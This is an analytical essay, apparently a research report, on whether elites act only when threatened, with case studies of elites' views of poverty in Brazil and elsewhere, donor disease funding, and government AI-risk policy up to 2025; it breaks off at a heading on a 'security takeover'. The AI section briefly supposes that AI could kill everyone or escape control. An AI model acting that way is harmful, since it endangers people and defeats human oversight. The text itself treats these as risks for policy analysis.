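South African elites came closest to the Brazilian pattern. Reis reports that they too regarded the poor as dangerous, feared private violence more than revolt, wanted the poor to live somewhere else, and trusted schools and the state. They were less accurate about their own society. Many said that South Africa was not truly unequal like Brazil or India, although India was more equal than South Africa.

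Elites in Bangladesh felt little threat from the poor. They thought of the poor as honest and uncorrupted, and blamed crime on a greedy middle class that wanted to consume like Westerners. They also preferred to leave poverty relief to non-governmental organisations, which Brazilian elites distrusted. This preference may have been realistic, since such organisations employed more people in Bangladesh than the public sector did. Bangladeshi elites treated the poor as an opportunity, but Lopez cites research by Naomi Hossain, who found that they steered social programmes towards poor people who could work and abandoned the old and the sick.

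Elites in the Philippines believed that poverty harmed them too, and they accepted a duty to help the poor. But the duty was to their own dependants, and fulfilling it earned them prestige. According to Lopez, this patronage weakened the state and kept the poor under their patrons' power. A strong sense of responsibility among elites can therefore work against public provision if it extends only to people they know personally. Lopez lists Haiti, South Africa and Malawi among the other cases where researchers reached pessimistic conclusions.

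Reis and Moore compared only disappointing cases, so their comparison cannot show what elites believe when they do act. Uruguay, which they did not cover, fills part of this gap. Its inequality is moderate by Latin American standards, and observers have generally judged its redistributive policies effective. Yet Lopez reports that when urban violence rose sharply during the 1990s and early 2000s, Uruguayan elites tended not to connect it with poverty. They thought poverty caused moral problems that did not affect their material interests.

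If this is right, Uruguay counts against the claim, because it sustained relatively generous policies even though its elite did not fear the poor. The counterexample is imperfect, though, because politicians needed the votes of the poor and may have feared losing office. Elites may also have felt more threatened when earlier governments created the policies.

### Distrust of the poor as voters

Elites may also hold back because they doubt the poor would benefit. López and colleagues analysed 56 interviews with Brazilian politicians, civil servants and business leaders, 42 of them from Reis's project in 1998 and 1999 and 14 from 2011 to 2013. In 49 interviews people said inequality harmed the elite, and nearly all called redistribution necessary. But in 39 they also described the poor, without prompting, as ignorant, uninformed or irrational. They worried that politicians would use social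 programmes to buy the votes of people too ignorant to notice, so the money would achieve nothing. They rarely thought the poor were lazy or undeserving.

To test the idea, the researchers surveyed 544 people in Brazil, South Africa and Uruguay between 2013 and 2015. In each country, they surveyed about 60 national legislators, 60 top civil servants and 60 business leaders. They chose people at random from lists of posts and replaced anyone who refused with another random choice. The response rate was 32 percent in Brazil, 41 percent in South Africa and 54 percent in Uruguay.

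Each respondent judged whether each of ten social policies was desirable and whether it was viable. The index of support is the share of policies the respondent called desirable multiplied by the share they called viable, so a person who called eight desirable and seven viable would score 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The researchers estimated how the score varied with several beliefs, controlling for factors such as age, sex, race, parents' education, ideology and type of elite. The last three rows of the table give the estimated change in the score associated with each belief.

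| | Brazil | South Africa | Uruguay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named an effect of poverty that could endanger their own safety | 68% | 84% | 64% |
| Called people like themselves responsible for solving inequality | 11% | 28% | 10% |
| Called most voters uninformed and irrational | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| Average support | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Change with perceived danger | +0.014 | +0.016 | +0.019 |
| Change with personal responsibility | −0.051 | −0.033 | −0.035 |
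| Change with distrust of voters | −0.134 | −0.100 | −0.033 |

Distrust of voters was associated with clearly lower support in Brazil and South Africa. In Uruguay, the estimate is too small to distinguish from zero once all the controls are included, although López and colleagues claim the same association there. About 70 percent of Uruguayan business leaders distrusted voters, compared with fewer than 15 percent of politicians and civil servants, so it is hard to tell whether any lower support there is related to distrust or to being in business.

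The estimates for perceived danger are also indistinguishable from zero in all three countries, which counts directly against the claim. If elites supported social policies only when they felt threatened, people who named no danger to their own safety should have scored much lower than the rest, but they scored about the same. The measure is crude, though. Respondents named only three effects of poverty, so those who left out crime may still have felt unsafe, and a yes-or-no measure cannot separate mild worry from dread. Respondents could also call a policy desirable without giving anything up for it, so their answers are better evidence that they paid attention to a problem than that they made it a priority.

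Reis's explanation does no better, because accepting responsibility was not associated with higher support in any of the three countries. Uruguay has the least inequality of the three, yet Uruguayans were the least likely to accept responsibility. The list of answers also included "government" and "businessmen", so a senator who chose "government" may have meant people like himself, although Reis's own interviewees did not think of themselves as the government.

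In the later survey, 60 percent of the Brazilian respondents said they would pay more tax for policies they considered desirable and viable, whereas Reis heard flat refusals in the 1990s. Opinions may have changed, but respondents may also have found it easier to say yes because the question was hypothetical and concerned policies they had just approved.

The interviews suggest a different account of the Brazilian case, in which the elites' weak belief was in efficacy, that is, that a remedy would work. People who think politicians will turn every programme into vote-buying do not really believe in the remedy, even if they call it desirable. Moraes Silva and López find outright fatalism in many interviews, including one with an official who said, "Once poor, forever poor." These people have de Swaan's attitude of concern with resignation, and the claim would predict their inaction. Both surveys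 asked whether policies were "viable", which may mean only that a government could introduce them, and neither asked whether the policies would make the respondent's street safer. The evidence therefore does not establish that Brazil's elites had the belief in efficacy that Reis attributes to them.

People may also offer such doubts as a polite excuse for not wanting to pay. López and colleagues reply that elites could have pushed the cost of redistribution onto the middle class and enjoyed safer streets, so they had no reason to invent objections. They add that respondents could hardly have foreseen their own scores. Neither reply rules out that the doubts were both sincere and convenient, like the medical theories of Hamburg's merchants. Race did not emerge as a significant theme in the interviews, although most poor Brazilians are black or brown, and the researchers suspect that interviewees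 avoided the subject. They also concede that distrust may partly result from failed policies, if elites blamed the poor after watching programmes fail.

### Who drove the cash transfers

Brazil did spend more on the poor in the 2000s. The left-wing Workers' Party won power early in the decade, expanded cash payments to poor families and raised the minimum wage faster than inflation. Income inequality fell. According to López and colleagues, business and other elites supported this programme at first, when economic growth and high commodity prices made it easy to afford. Their support faded when a recession made more substantial redistribution necessary.

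An elected party thus took the initiative, and the wider elite consented while this demanded little of it. López and colleagues give this history only a paragraph and offer no evidence about what the party's leaders feared or wanted. One chief executive, interviewed in 2012 or 2013, was sure that the main cash programme, Bolsa Família, was a project to win votes and stay in power. If he was right, the poor had become useful to politicians, which in de Swaan's terms is an opportunity rather than a threat, although a party that needs poor people's votes also has reason to fear losing them.

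Fear of crime does not explain the timing of the expansion well. It was already widespread in Reis's survey of 1993 and 1994, about a decade earlier. Interviewees also mentioned violence more often after inequality had fallen. In the later interviews, 13 of the 14 people mentioned it, compared with 62 percent of the 42 people interviewed earlier. These samples are too small to establish a trend, but they give no sign that fear surged before the spending expanded, whereas a change of government did come first.

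## Donor money for infectious diseases and pandemic preparedness

Rich governments spend far more on controlling some diseases in poor countries than others. A few of these diseases could easily infect people in the donor countries, while others almost never reach them. If elites pay only for protection against dangers that also threaten them, most of the money should go to the diseases that could easily spread to donor countries.

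Donor funding is in one respect a better test than Hamburg or Brazil. The same officials chose among many diseases in the same years, so national history and voters' general mood can't explain why a ministry funded work on one disease and ignored another. Aid budgets also record what governments gave up, so they measure priority rather than attention.

### Money and disease burden

In *Donor funding priorities for communicable disease control in the developing world*, Jeremy Shiffman (2006) calculated how much 42 major donors gave between 1996 and 2003 to control each of 20 infectious diseases that had long caused heavy losses in poor countries. He then compared each total with the harm the disease did.

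Health researchers usually measure that harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one lost year of healthy life. A person who dies ten years early loses ten, and a person who lives ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health loses two. If donors cared only about need, and every disease cost the same to prevent, they would spend about the same amount per DALY on each. Donors who cared only about their own citizens would spend most on diseases that worry people in industrialised countries.

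Donor spending was far from proportional to the harm each disease caused. *One step forward, one step sideways* (Lexchin, 2010) cites Shiffman's finding that donors spent almost $2,500 a year per DALY on polio but $0.58 on acute respiratory infections such as pneumonia. Respiratory infections caused more than a quarter of the burden of the 20 diseases studied but received less than 3 percent of the direct aid. Malaria was also badly underfunded relative to the harm it caused.

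HIV/AIDS received nearly two-thirds of rich governments' aid for infectious disease control in the 1990s but caused just over a quarter of the burden, according to Shiffman's *Donor funding priorities for disease control*. The study covers 1976 to 2000, although his university posted it online in 2023. Respiratory infections caused almost as much of the burden as HIV/AIDS but received less than a cent per healthy year lost. This figure differs from the later $0.58 because the two studies cover different donors and years.

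*Priorities in Global Assistance for Health, AIDS, and Population* (MacKellar, 2005) extended the comparison to all forms of ill health. The last column below divides each condition's share of aid by its share of the burden, so a value of 1 would mean that aid was proportional to the burden.

| Condition | Share of burden, 2001 | Share of health aid, 2003 | Aid share divided by burden share |
|---|---|---|---|
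| HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted diseases | 5.8% | 25.9% | 4.5 |
| Other infectious diseases | 23.6% | 10.2% | 0.4 |
| Maternal and newborn health | 8.3% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| Nutritional deficiencies | 2.1% | 2.8% | 1.3 |
| Non-communicable diseases, such as cancer | 48.9% | 0% | 0 |
| Injuries | 11.2% | 0% | 0 |

HIV/AIDS and other sexually transmitted diseases received about ten times as much aid as other infections, relative to the harm they did. The remaining 45 percent of the aid went to general purposes such as clinics and medical training, which help against many conditions. MacKellar's data record promises rather than payments and leave out private foundations. These limitations are too small to explain the growth in aid for HIV/AIDS, which rose from $77 million in 1993 to $1,754 million in 2003, adjusted for inflation.

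### Which diseases fit the claim

Shiffman's earlier work identified several influences on donors besides disease burden, including how fast a disease spreads, whether cheap treatments exist, who its victims are, and how likely people in donor countries are to catch it. The last comes closest to a self-interested threat, and the table gives a rough judgement of how well it predicts funding.

| Disease | Danger to people in rich countries | Donors' response | Does it fit? |
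|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | Already spreading there | Largest share of disease aid | Yes |
| SARS | Could arrive by air and spread | Enormous sums after several hundred deaths | Yes |
| Malaria, until 2003 | Low | Little for the harm it did | Yes |
| Diarrhoeal diseases | Low where water is clean | Very little | Yes |
| Polio | Nearly gone, but could return | Most money per DALY | Partly |
| Tuberculosis | Present, and carried through the air | Far less than HIV/AIDS | Poorly |
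| Acute respiratory infections | Common everywhere | Least money per DALY | No |
| River blindness and guinea worm | Almost none | Decades of American support | No |

HIV/AIDS and SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome, which appeared in 2002) support the claim best. SARS killed few people, but it spread quickly between wealthy cities. Polio is harder to interpret because decades of vaccination had removed most of its burden. Finding and preventing the last cases is expensive, so the spending per DALY looks huge. Donors also stood to gain from eradication, since countries could then stop vaccinating against polio.

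Funding for tuberculosis suggests that donors' own exposure to a disease isn't the only thing that determines how much they give. Like HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis infects people in rich and poor countries, with many of the cases in poor ones. Yet the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) reports that HIV/AIDS received three times as much money, even though tuberculosis and malaria together caused more harm in developing countries.

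Respiratory infections are the hardest case for the claim that governments act only when they feel threatened, since they spread easily and kill people in rich countries too. Yet officials in those countries did not treat them as a leading danger. *Lung Infection*, an article on public health priorities, reports that the US National Institutes of Health spent $287 million on research into lung infections in 2004 and $1.63 billion on defence against biological weapons. The agency thus spent nearly six times as much on a possible attack as on infections that were already killing Americans.

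One could still argue that donors act only when they feel threatened, because pneumonia in a poor country adds little to the danger that an adult with access to antibiotics already faces at home. Donors' fear of what might arrive from abroad would then also explain why they spend little on malaria and pneumonia. This is plausible, but it defines danger to match what donors already fund.

Fear of infection cannot explain why the US aid agency USAID helped pay to fight river blindness and guinea worm, because both diseases posed hardly any danger to Americans. According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, USAID became the largest donor to a 28-year West African programme against river blindness, which is caused by parasitic worms. It contributed $75 million. USAID also helped fund the campaign against guinea worm, which cut cases from 3.5 million to fewer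 than 35,000. But the river blindness money averaged less than $3 million a year, so a defender of the claim could reply that it required no real sacrifice.

Maternal and newborn health is a counterexample involving more money. Complications of childbirth are not contagious, yet MacKellar's figures imply that donors committed about $1.1 billion to this area in 2003, almost twice what it would have received if funding had been proportional to disease burden. Part of that money paid for family planning, which some governments valued because it slowed population growth, so self-interest may have played some part, though it would not have been an interest in protection against disease.

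Donors gave no direct aid for cancer and heart disease, which fits the claim because neither can spread to donors. MacKellar gives a simpler reason, that donors did not think treating these diseases would help the poor.

### Donors who follow one another

Shiffman concluded that neither the needs of poor countries nor the interests of rich ones explain the whole pattern, and that donors may imitate one another. A ministry that knows little about twenty diseases can save effort by funding what respected ministries already fund. If those ministries make a poor choice, others will repeat it.

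Baccini, Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi, in *The social construction of global health priorities*, tested this idea on health aid from 23 donor countries between 1990 and 2017. To measure contact between donors, they counted the international health organisations that each pair both belonged to. They then examined whether a donor's spending on a disease in a recipient country followed what its contacts had given for the same disease there a year earlier.

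Suppose donor A shares 40 organisations with B and 10 with C, and that B puts 60 percent of its aid to Kenya into HIV/AIDS while C puts in 20 percent. The pull on A towards HIV/AIDS in Kenya is 40 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 = 26. If B and C swapped priorities, the pull would fall to 40 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.6 = 14, because A shares more organisations with B than with C.

Donors tended to follow their contacts. When the pull of those contacts rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, the aid predicted by Baccini and colleagues rose from 0.29 to 1.10 on a logarithmic scale. An equivalent rise in the cost of saving a DALY lowered predicted aid only from 0.72 to 0.67. The burden of a disease had no detectable effect on how donors divided money among diseases within a country, although it had a small effect on which countries they helped.

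These results don't rule out fear as a motive. The comparison holds constant everything about a donor and a recipient in a given year, including the distance and tourist travel between them, but it doesn't measure how dangerous each disease was to the donor. If HIV/AIDS frightened several closely connected governments at about the same time, their similar budgets would look like imitation. The estimated effect also falls by about half when Baccini and colleagues allow for donors following their trading partners. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether donors copied each other or listened to the same experts.

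Malaria funding doesn't fit even a weaker version of the claim, in which one frightened government pays first and others copy it without much thought about their own exposure. Lexchin reports that malaria research received as little as $84 million a year in the late 1990s, and that the Gates Foundation then put in $1.2 billion from 2000 onwards. The heads of the Seattle foundation had little reason to fear malaria for themselves. The foundation is not a government, but any governments that followed its lead were following a donor that was not in danger.

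Large donors can also distort the priorities of the countries they help. *Show me the money*, a study of American health aid, reports that Rwanda received $47 million for HIV/AIDS and $18 million for malaria when malaria was the leading cause of death and about 3 percent of people had HIV. A Rwandan government report blamed the donors for "a gross misallocation of resources".

### How a disease becomes a threat

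Imitation explains how a priority spreads but not where it came from. Shiffman (2009) argues in *A social explanation for the rise and fall of global health issues* that a disease becomes a priority when its policy community, the network of researchers, officials, campaigners and organisations concerned with it, both finds a way of presenting it that persuades political leaders and builds institutions to keep making the case. The case studies behind this theory, described in *A social theory on issue ascendance in global health* (Shiffman, 2008), cover HIV/AIDS, malaria, pneumonia, and the survival of mothers and newborns.

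Nearly all such communities argue that their problem is severe and neglected, that people can solve it, and that solving it would bring great benefits. The arguments about severity and solutions correspond to two of de Swaan's beliefs, awareness and efficacy. The argument about neglect comes closest to responsibility, but it leaves open who should pay.

Leaders also have to find the case believable and relevant to their own lives. Shiffman suggests that polio campaigners succeeded partly because many older people in rich countries remembered the disease. These people were no longer in much danger, so remembered fear may have motivated them the way present fear motivates people in de Swaan's account.

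This theory helps explain why officials regard one danger as a threat and another as part of ordinary life, which the claim about threats leaves unexplained. Peter Piot, who led the United Nations programme UNAIDS, worked to present AIDS as a danger to the world's security and development as well as to health. AIDS had its own UN agency, a vast American aid programme and hundreds of campaigning groups. People working on pneumonia had struggled to build anything similar. In Shiffman's account, pneumonia received little attention because nobody had the means to keep presenting it to leaders as urgent.

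According to the theory, fear is partly a result of advocacy, but it can still be important. Shiffman himself advises health campaigners to present their issue as a threat to national security or economic development where they can. If leaders respond best to that message, self-interest still matters, and advocates influence which dangers leaders see as threats to their own interests.

It is also uncertain whether strong institutions bring in aid. Organisations such as UNAIDS cost money, and governments had to decide to create them. When a disease has both strong institutions and a lot of aid, the institutions may have attracted the money, or an earlier decision to prioritise the disease may have produced both. Shiffman proposed his theory for others to test and left open how much death tolls and cheap treatments matter.

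Later evidence gives it limited support. *Shifting patterns and competing explanations for infectious disease priority in global health* (Smith, Parashar and colleagues, 2024) followed the priority given to eight diseases from 2000 to 2022 in aid, scientific research, the drug industry and the news. Priority didn't consistently match the number of deaths in any of the four areas. Nor did it consistently match the diseases' prominence in UN development goals, which the researchers treated as a sign of shared norms. Between 2000 and 2019, diarrhoeal diseases killed about 1.4 times as many people as HIV/AIDS, yet the main database of health aid doesn't track money for them separately. Priority for individual diseases also rose and fell sharply from year to year. Institutions usually change slowly, so their influence is a better explanation for why AIDS stayed important for decades than for these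 sudden changes.

### Preparing for the next pandemic

Outbreaks can cause such jumps, but the priority they create may not last. In 2005, MacKellar listed SARS, bioterrorism and the possibility of a deadly influenza pandemic among the events that had made governments take global health more seriously. Yet in 2019 donors spent less than 1 percent of health aid on preparing health systems for pandemics, according to figures that Baccini and colleagues cite. Similarly, city governments in the nineteenth century let their health boards lapse between cholera epidemics.

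Covid-19 gave elites unusually strong grounds for two of the beliefs de Swaan describes, that the danger could reach them and that action could reduce it. It put the British prime minister in intensive care and the American president in hospital, and it closed businesses and parliaments. Regulators approved effective vaccines within a year. As expected, coronaviruses overtook HIV/AIDS in 2020 in several of the areas that Smith and colleagues and others have studied.

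Much of that effort went into responding to a pandemic already under way. Preparedness means paying in advance for laboratories, disease surveillance and trained staff, including in countries that cannot afford them. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that this would take about $10.5 billion a year in additional international money. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank that year and initially pledged about $2 billion, less than a fifth of one year's estimated need. The fund later sought at least $2 billion more, and by October 2024 donors had pledged about half of that. By then it had awarded grants of roughly $885 million, which countries receive over several years. The fund is only one channel for such money, so these figures leave out some of what governments spent on preparedness.

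Older priorities meanwhile kept most of their money. *Global health 2050*, a report on reducing early deaths, finds that in 2022 about three-quarters of the $31 billion in aid for programmes in individual countries went to a set of priority infections and maternal health conditions. It also argues for continued investment in pandemic preparedness.

The timing of the shortfall is weak evidence that governments act only when they feel threatened. A fading threat would be the simplest explanation, since pledges were easier to obtain while the pandemic was recent. But the wars and inflation that soon drew leaders' attention away also left governments with less to give. *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning* describes recent cuts to the WHO and USAID that also threaten work on HIV/AIDS, malaria and maternal health. Governments that make such broad cuts have not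 necessarily changed their minds about pandemics.

Doubt about the remedy seems less likely after the success of the vaccines, but that success may have encouraged misplaced confidence. An official who saw scientists produce a vaccine in under a year could reasonably conclude that the world can respond quickly next time and needs less preparation. Preparedness also produces few visible results, because its best outcome is an outbreak that never grows. Donors tend to prefer programmes with clear short-term results, according to the same study of funding disparities.

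Governments also have a reason to hold back because each country, like the households near a source of infection, benefits from surveillance that others pay for. Large countries have more reason to pay than small ones. Suppose a dollar spent on preparedness prevents ten dollars of losses worldwide, and countries bear those losses in proportion to their economies. A country with 3 percent of the world economy saves 30 cents for each dollar it spends, so a selfish government would wait for others to pay. A country with 25 percent saves $2.50, so it gains by paying even if nobody else does.

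The United States has about a quarter of the world economy. If these numbers are roughly right, free-riding can explain why smaller donors gave little, but not why the United States made cuts. American officials may have stopped worrying about pandemics, or they may have expected to protect their own country more cheaply at home. Covid-19 gave them some reason to expect that, because rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses for their own populations. Those countries could not keep the virus out, but they got protection sooner than poorer countries, much as wealthy Brazilians bought guards and bulletproof cars.

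Data on what governments spend on protection at home would help to separate these explanations. Governments that no longer felt threatened would cut spending on their own vaccine factories and stockpiles as well as their contributions abroad. Governments that still felt threatened but trusted national protection would keep funding the factories and stockpiles while underfunding the Pandemic Fund. Pledges to the Pandemic Fund are not enough to tell the two apart, because they cover only what governments paid for one another.

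## Governments and AI risk before the incidents of 2026

Before 2026, officials deciding about AI risk had no past disaster comparable to the pandemics that officials could remember when deciding how much to spend on pandemic risk. They had to rely on forecasts, arguments, and what existing systems could already do.

### Muehlhauser's question in 2013

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser put a question to readers of the web forum LessWrong: "Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?" He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian group that studied the dangers of AI, and he wanted to know whether leaders would cope without the special efforts that groups like his thought necessary. He set out a hopeful case, based on an outline by the researcher Carl Shulman, but did not endorse it. It has three premises:

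1. AI will give visible warning signs before it becomes dangerous. New ideas usually need years of adjustment before they work well, and performance in vision, speech and games had mostly improved smoothly.
2. Elites who see the signs will take safety measures. Governments had already acted on asteroids and put large sums into climate change, and with AI even selfish leaders would have a reason to reduce the risk.
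3. The measures will be adequate. Leaders can find good experts by simple signs such as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help make later ones safe, and rivals can escape an arms race.

The second premise goes further than the claim that elites won't act unless they are in danger, because it implies that such danger is nearly enough to make them act.

Muehlhauser doubted all three premises. He put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signs above 10 percent. He also thought elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, as before the 2008 financial crisis, and expected their safety measures to fall short. The hopeful outcome requires all three premises to hold, so if their chances are 85, 70 and 40 percent, each assuming the earlier ones are true, its chance is only 24 percent. In *Elites and AI*, a follow-up that collected other people's opinions, Muehlhauser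 answered his own question "probably not".

Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, was more optimistic. He argued that AI could cause a catastrophe for people now alive as well as for future generations, so even leaders who don't care about the far future will want to prevent it. Jones made the same point with a calculation twelve years later. Sinick also expected warnings to reach politicians through advisers who listen to scientists.

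Other participants were unconvinced, since calling AI a catastrophic risk won't persuade a leader who thinks somebody can simply unplug the machine. One participant also argued that selfishness helps no more with AI than with climate change, because both have the same free-rider problem. If so, leaders could want safety for the reasons Sinick gives and still each leave others to pay for it.

The economist James Miller thought self-interest could even make matters worse. He compared investing in dangerous AI to betting on a horse when the world will end if the horse loses. Suppose a £100 bet has a 20 percent chance of returning £300. The expected return is normally only £60, so the bet is a bad one. But if the world ends when the horse loses, the gambler's £100 would be worthless in that case even if he hadn't bet it. A selfish gambler therefore considers only the case where the horse wins,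 in which he triples his money.

Miller's argument works for someone whose bet doesn't affect the race, such as a small investor in an AI firm, but it is much weaker for the head of a frontier developer, whose decisions about how fast to move change the chance that the world ends. Anna Salamon, another researcher at Muehlhauser's institute, started from the same fact, that nobody profits if AI kills everyone, but concluded that everyone therefore has a reason to solve the problem together.

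Much of the disagreement depends on whether smaller harms come first. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, expected each problem in controlling AI to come after slightly easier ones with slightly lower stakes, so that people would learn as they went. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected elites to scramble at the last minute, probably too late to matter.

### From Bletchley to Paris

The first sign of AI risk to reach most politicians was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Within four months, 58 percent of American adults had heard of it, according to a poll cited in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025). In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a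 global priority and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit the signatories to spend any money.

Some governments funded work on AI risk. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in 2023, and that November it hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The United States also founded an institute that November, and Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for their own. The G7 group of rich democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that included testing models for biological threats. President Biden went further with an executive order that required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results, as *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025)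 describes.

A second summit followed in Seoul in 2024. By the third, in Paris in February 2025, the mood had changed. NPR reported that US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech with "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety" and said he had come to talk about opportunity (Shivaram, 2025). Britain and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement, and the meeting ended with announcements of more than 100 billion in investment, roughly a thousand times the funding for Britain's taskforce.

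Britain then renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, which stopped working on AI bias. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and took on the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The G7 leaders' statement on AI that June did not contain the word "safety".

What governments had committed changed less than what their leaders said:

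| Step | What governments committed | Position by August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul summits | Voluntary promises and a scientific report | The next summit concentrated on economic opportunity |
| G7 code of conduct | Voluntary guidance for developers | The G7's new statement left out most risks |
| British institute | £100 million and staff | New name and narrower scope, but still working |
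| American reporting order | A binding duty to report | President Trump had revoked it in January |
| EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Binding duties and a staffed office | Duties in force, with no enforcement until August 2026 |

The retreat was mostly a loss of attention and voluntary cooperation. The American order was an important exception, and Kraus adds that the European Commission withdrew a planned AI liability law while Britain kept delaying its AI bill. American states meanwhile continued to pass AI laws, including 18 in California. The retreat was therefore smaller than the speeches in Paris suggest. Governments had also done less before it than the speeches suggest, because none of the measures in the table limited how fast a frontier developer could work.

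Britain's early action also gives only weak support to the claim about threats. Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, attributes much of it to then prime minister Rishi Sunak's repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates. In 2023 politicians knew they understood little about AI, and the people who could explain it often warned them about it too. This looks like the influence of expert networks, much as Sinick had predicted. The experts may have influenced Sunak by making him afraid for Britain, but Leicht gives no evidence of what Sunak felt. The sacrifice was also small, since £100 million is less than a hundredth of one percent of annual British public spending.

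### Why governments turned away

One explanation is that AI had not yet hurt anyone powerful. Leicht notes that many political causes gain support once the harm they warn of occurs. American support for nuclear power dropped after Three Mile Island, and terrorist attacks tend to bring restrictions on migration. AI might go well until it goes very badly, without any useful warning. Whittlestone similarly suggests, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, that an AI incident could revive governments' concern.

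But governments were worried in 2023, when AI had caused no disaster either, so the lack of harm cannot alone explain why they worried less in 2025. It may explain why their concern was fragile, since fear based on forecasts could fade as people used chatbots every day and nothing terrible happened. Kraus cites polls in which optimism about AI products rose by 10 percent in France and Germany and 4 percent in the United States between 2022 and 2024. These polls surveyed the public, but if officials' views moved the same way, the decline in governments' concern would fit the claim well.

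Changes of government explain more of the timing. Kraus considers the Trump administration the main cause of the turn. It saw regulation as an obstacle to innovation, disliked European penalties on American firms, and distrusted international agreements. Some Republicans also suspected that "AI safety" was a cover for left-wing social policy. Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy nonprofit of promoting standards that matched "Biden-era censorship". People with such suspicions may dismiss a warning because of who delivers it, without considering whether the danger could affect them.

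However, two politicians changed course without losing office. In 2022, President Emmanuel Macron's government proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. In late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. Governor Jared Polis of Colorado signed a major AI law in 2024 and then supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws.

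Economic hope explains the French case better. France had an AI company to protect in Mistral, which raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder who had been President Macron's minister for digital affairs, warned that the cost of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral".

Rivalry with China pushed in the same direction. In late 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach superhuman AI first. In January 2025 a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused a record loss in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia. A few weeks later in Paris, Vance warned that too much regulation could cripple the industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025). European governments had a similar worry, since most of the best models came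 from the United States and China.

Economic hope and rivalry explain the most, because they fit both France in 2023 and the United States in 2025. The change of president explains why the American turn was so abrupt. Voters did little to stop it. Leicht observes that people support AI safety rules when a pollster asks about them but don't mention AI when they list the issues that matter most to them, and that Democrats hardly protested Vance's speech.

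Leaders in Paris still acted partly out of fear, but mainly fear of losing markets and power to others. If governments act on AI risk only when they feel threatened by AI themselves, leaders with that fear would do little about it. Testing whether this explains the change since 2023 would take private evidence that the same officials felt threatened by AI itself that year and had since stopped feeling that way.

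### When the threat is a rival state

Political scientists use the term securitisation for the process by which people come to accept an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. An official or expert presents something as a danger to the survival of a thing people value. If the audience is persuaded, the government can act in ways that ordinary politics would not allow, for example in secret or without the usual debate. The danger need not be real. The thing to protect is usually a nation, but when it is humanity as a whole, scholars call the process macrosecuritisation.

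Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for both versions in 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and news organisations. They coded each passage by theme and counted how often each theme appeared. They also distinguished threat-based language, in which the writer names an enemy and demands urgent action, from risk-based language, in which the writer treats harm as something for ordinary institutions to manage.

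A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the president and Congress, framed AI mostly in terms of threats. It mentioned China 696 times, and about 11 percent of its coded passages concerned militarisation and 3 percent regulation. In Biden's executive order, under 2 percent concerned militarisation and 20 percent regulation. Most of the technical experts wrote about dangers to humanity. These counts measure language rather than policy, and a security commission would naturally write about enemies. They do show that two official bodies in the same country could both call AI a security matter and mean quite different problems.

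The difference matters because a state that is protecting itself may or may not protect anyone else:

| What the government fears | What it might do | Effect on other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists using AI to design a pathogen | Make developers limit what their models can do in biology | Safer |
| China copying American models | Make developers guard their models against theft | Often safer, since criminals cannot steal them either |
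| China building powerful AI first | Speed up development and take more risks | More dangerous |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give an example of narrow self-interest that helped everyone. The United States ended its biological weapons programme partly to keep its adversaries from acquiring the same weapons, and the world became safer from biological attack. They also cite Sears, who found that earlier attempts to treat a danger as a threat to all humanity failed mainly because of rivalry between great powers.

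A threat to their own interests can therefore lead decision-makers to adopt real safety measures, but only if they think the danger comes from the technology. If they think it comes from a rival, the patriotism that might have motivated them to support safety can instead motivate them to develop AI faster. In the most extreme case that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider, a country bombs a rival's data centres to keep the rival from gaining an unbeatable lead.

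Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of a race with China is already lowering safety standards for AI in weapons and critical infrastructure. They compare this with the nuclear arms race against the Soviet Union, when American engineers still asked how much risk was acceptable. One of them, Chauncey Starr, who had helped build the atomic bomb, proposed an explicit limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

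No government has agreed to an equivalent limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies are setting their own. They partly blame AI safety organisations, whose warnings about extinction they consider speculative and likely to intensify the AI race. This is a serious challenge to the advocates of 2023, because a minister who hears from an expert that AI could be as powerful as nuclear weapons may decide to be careful with it or try to get it first.

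### The prediction of a security takeover

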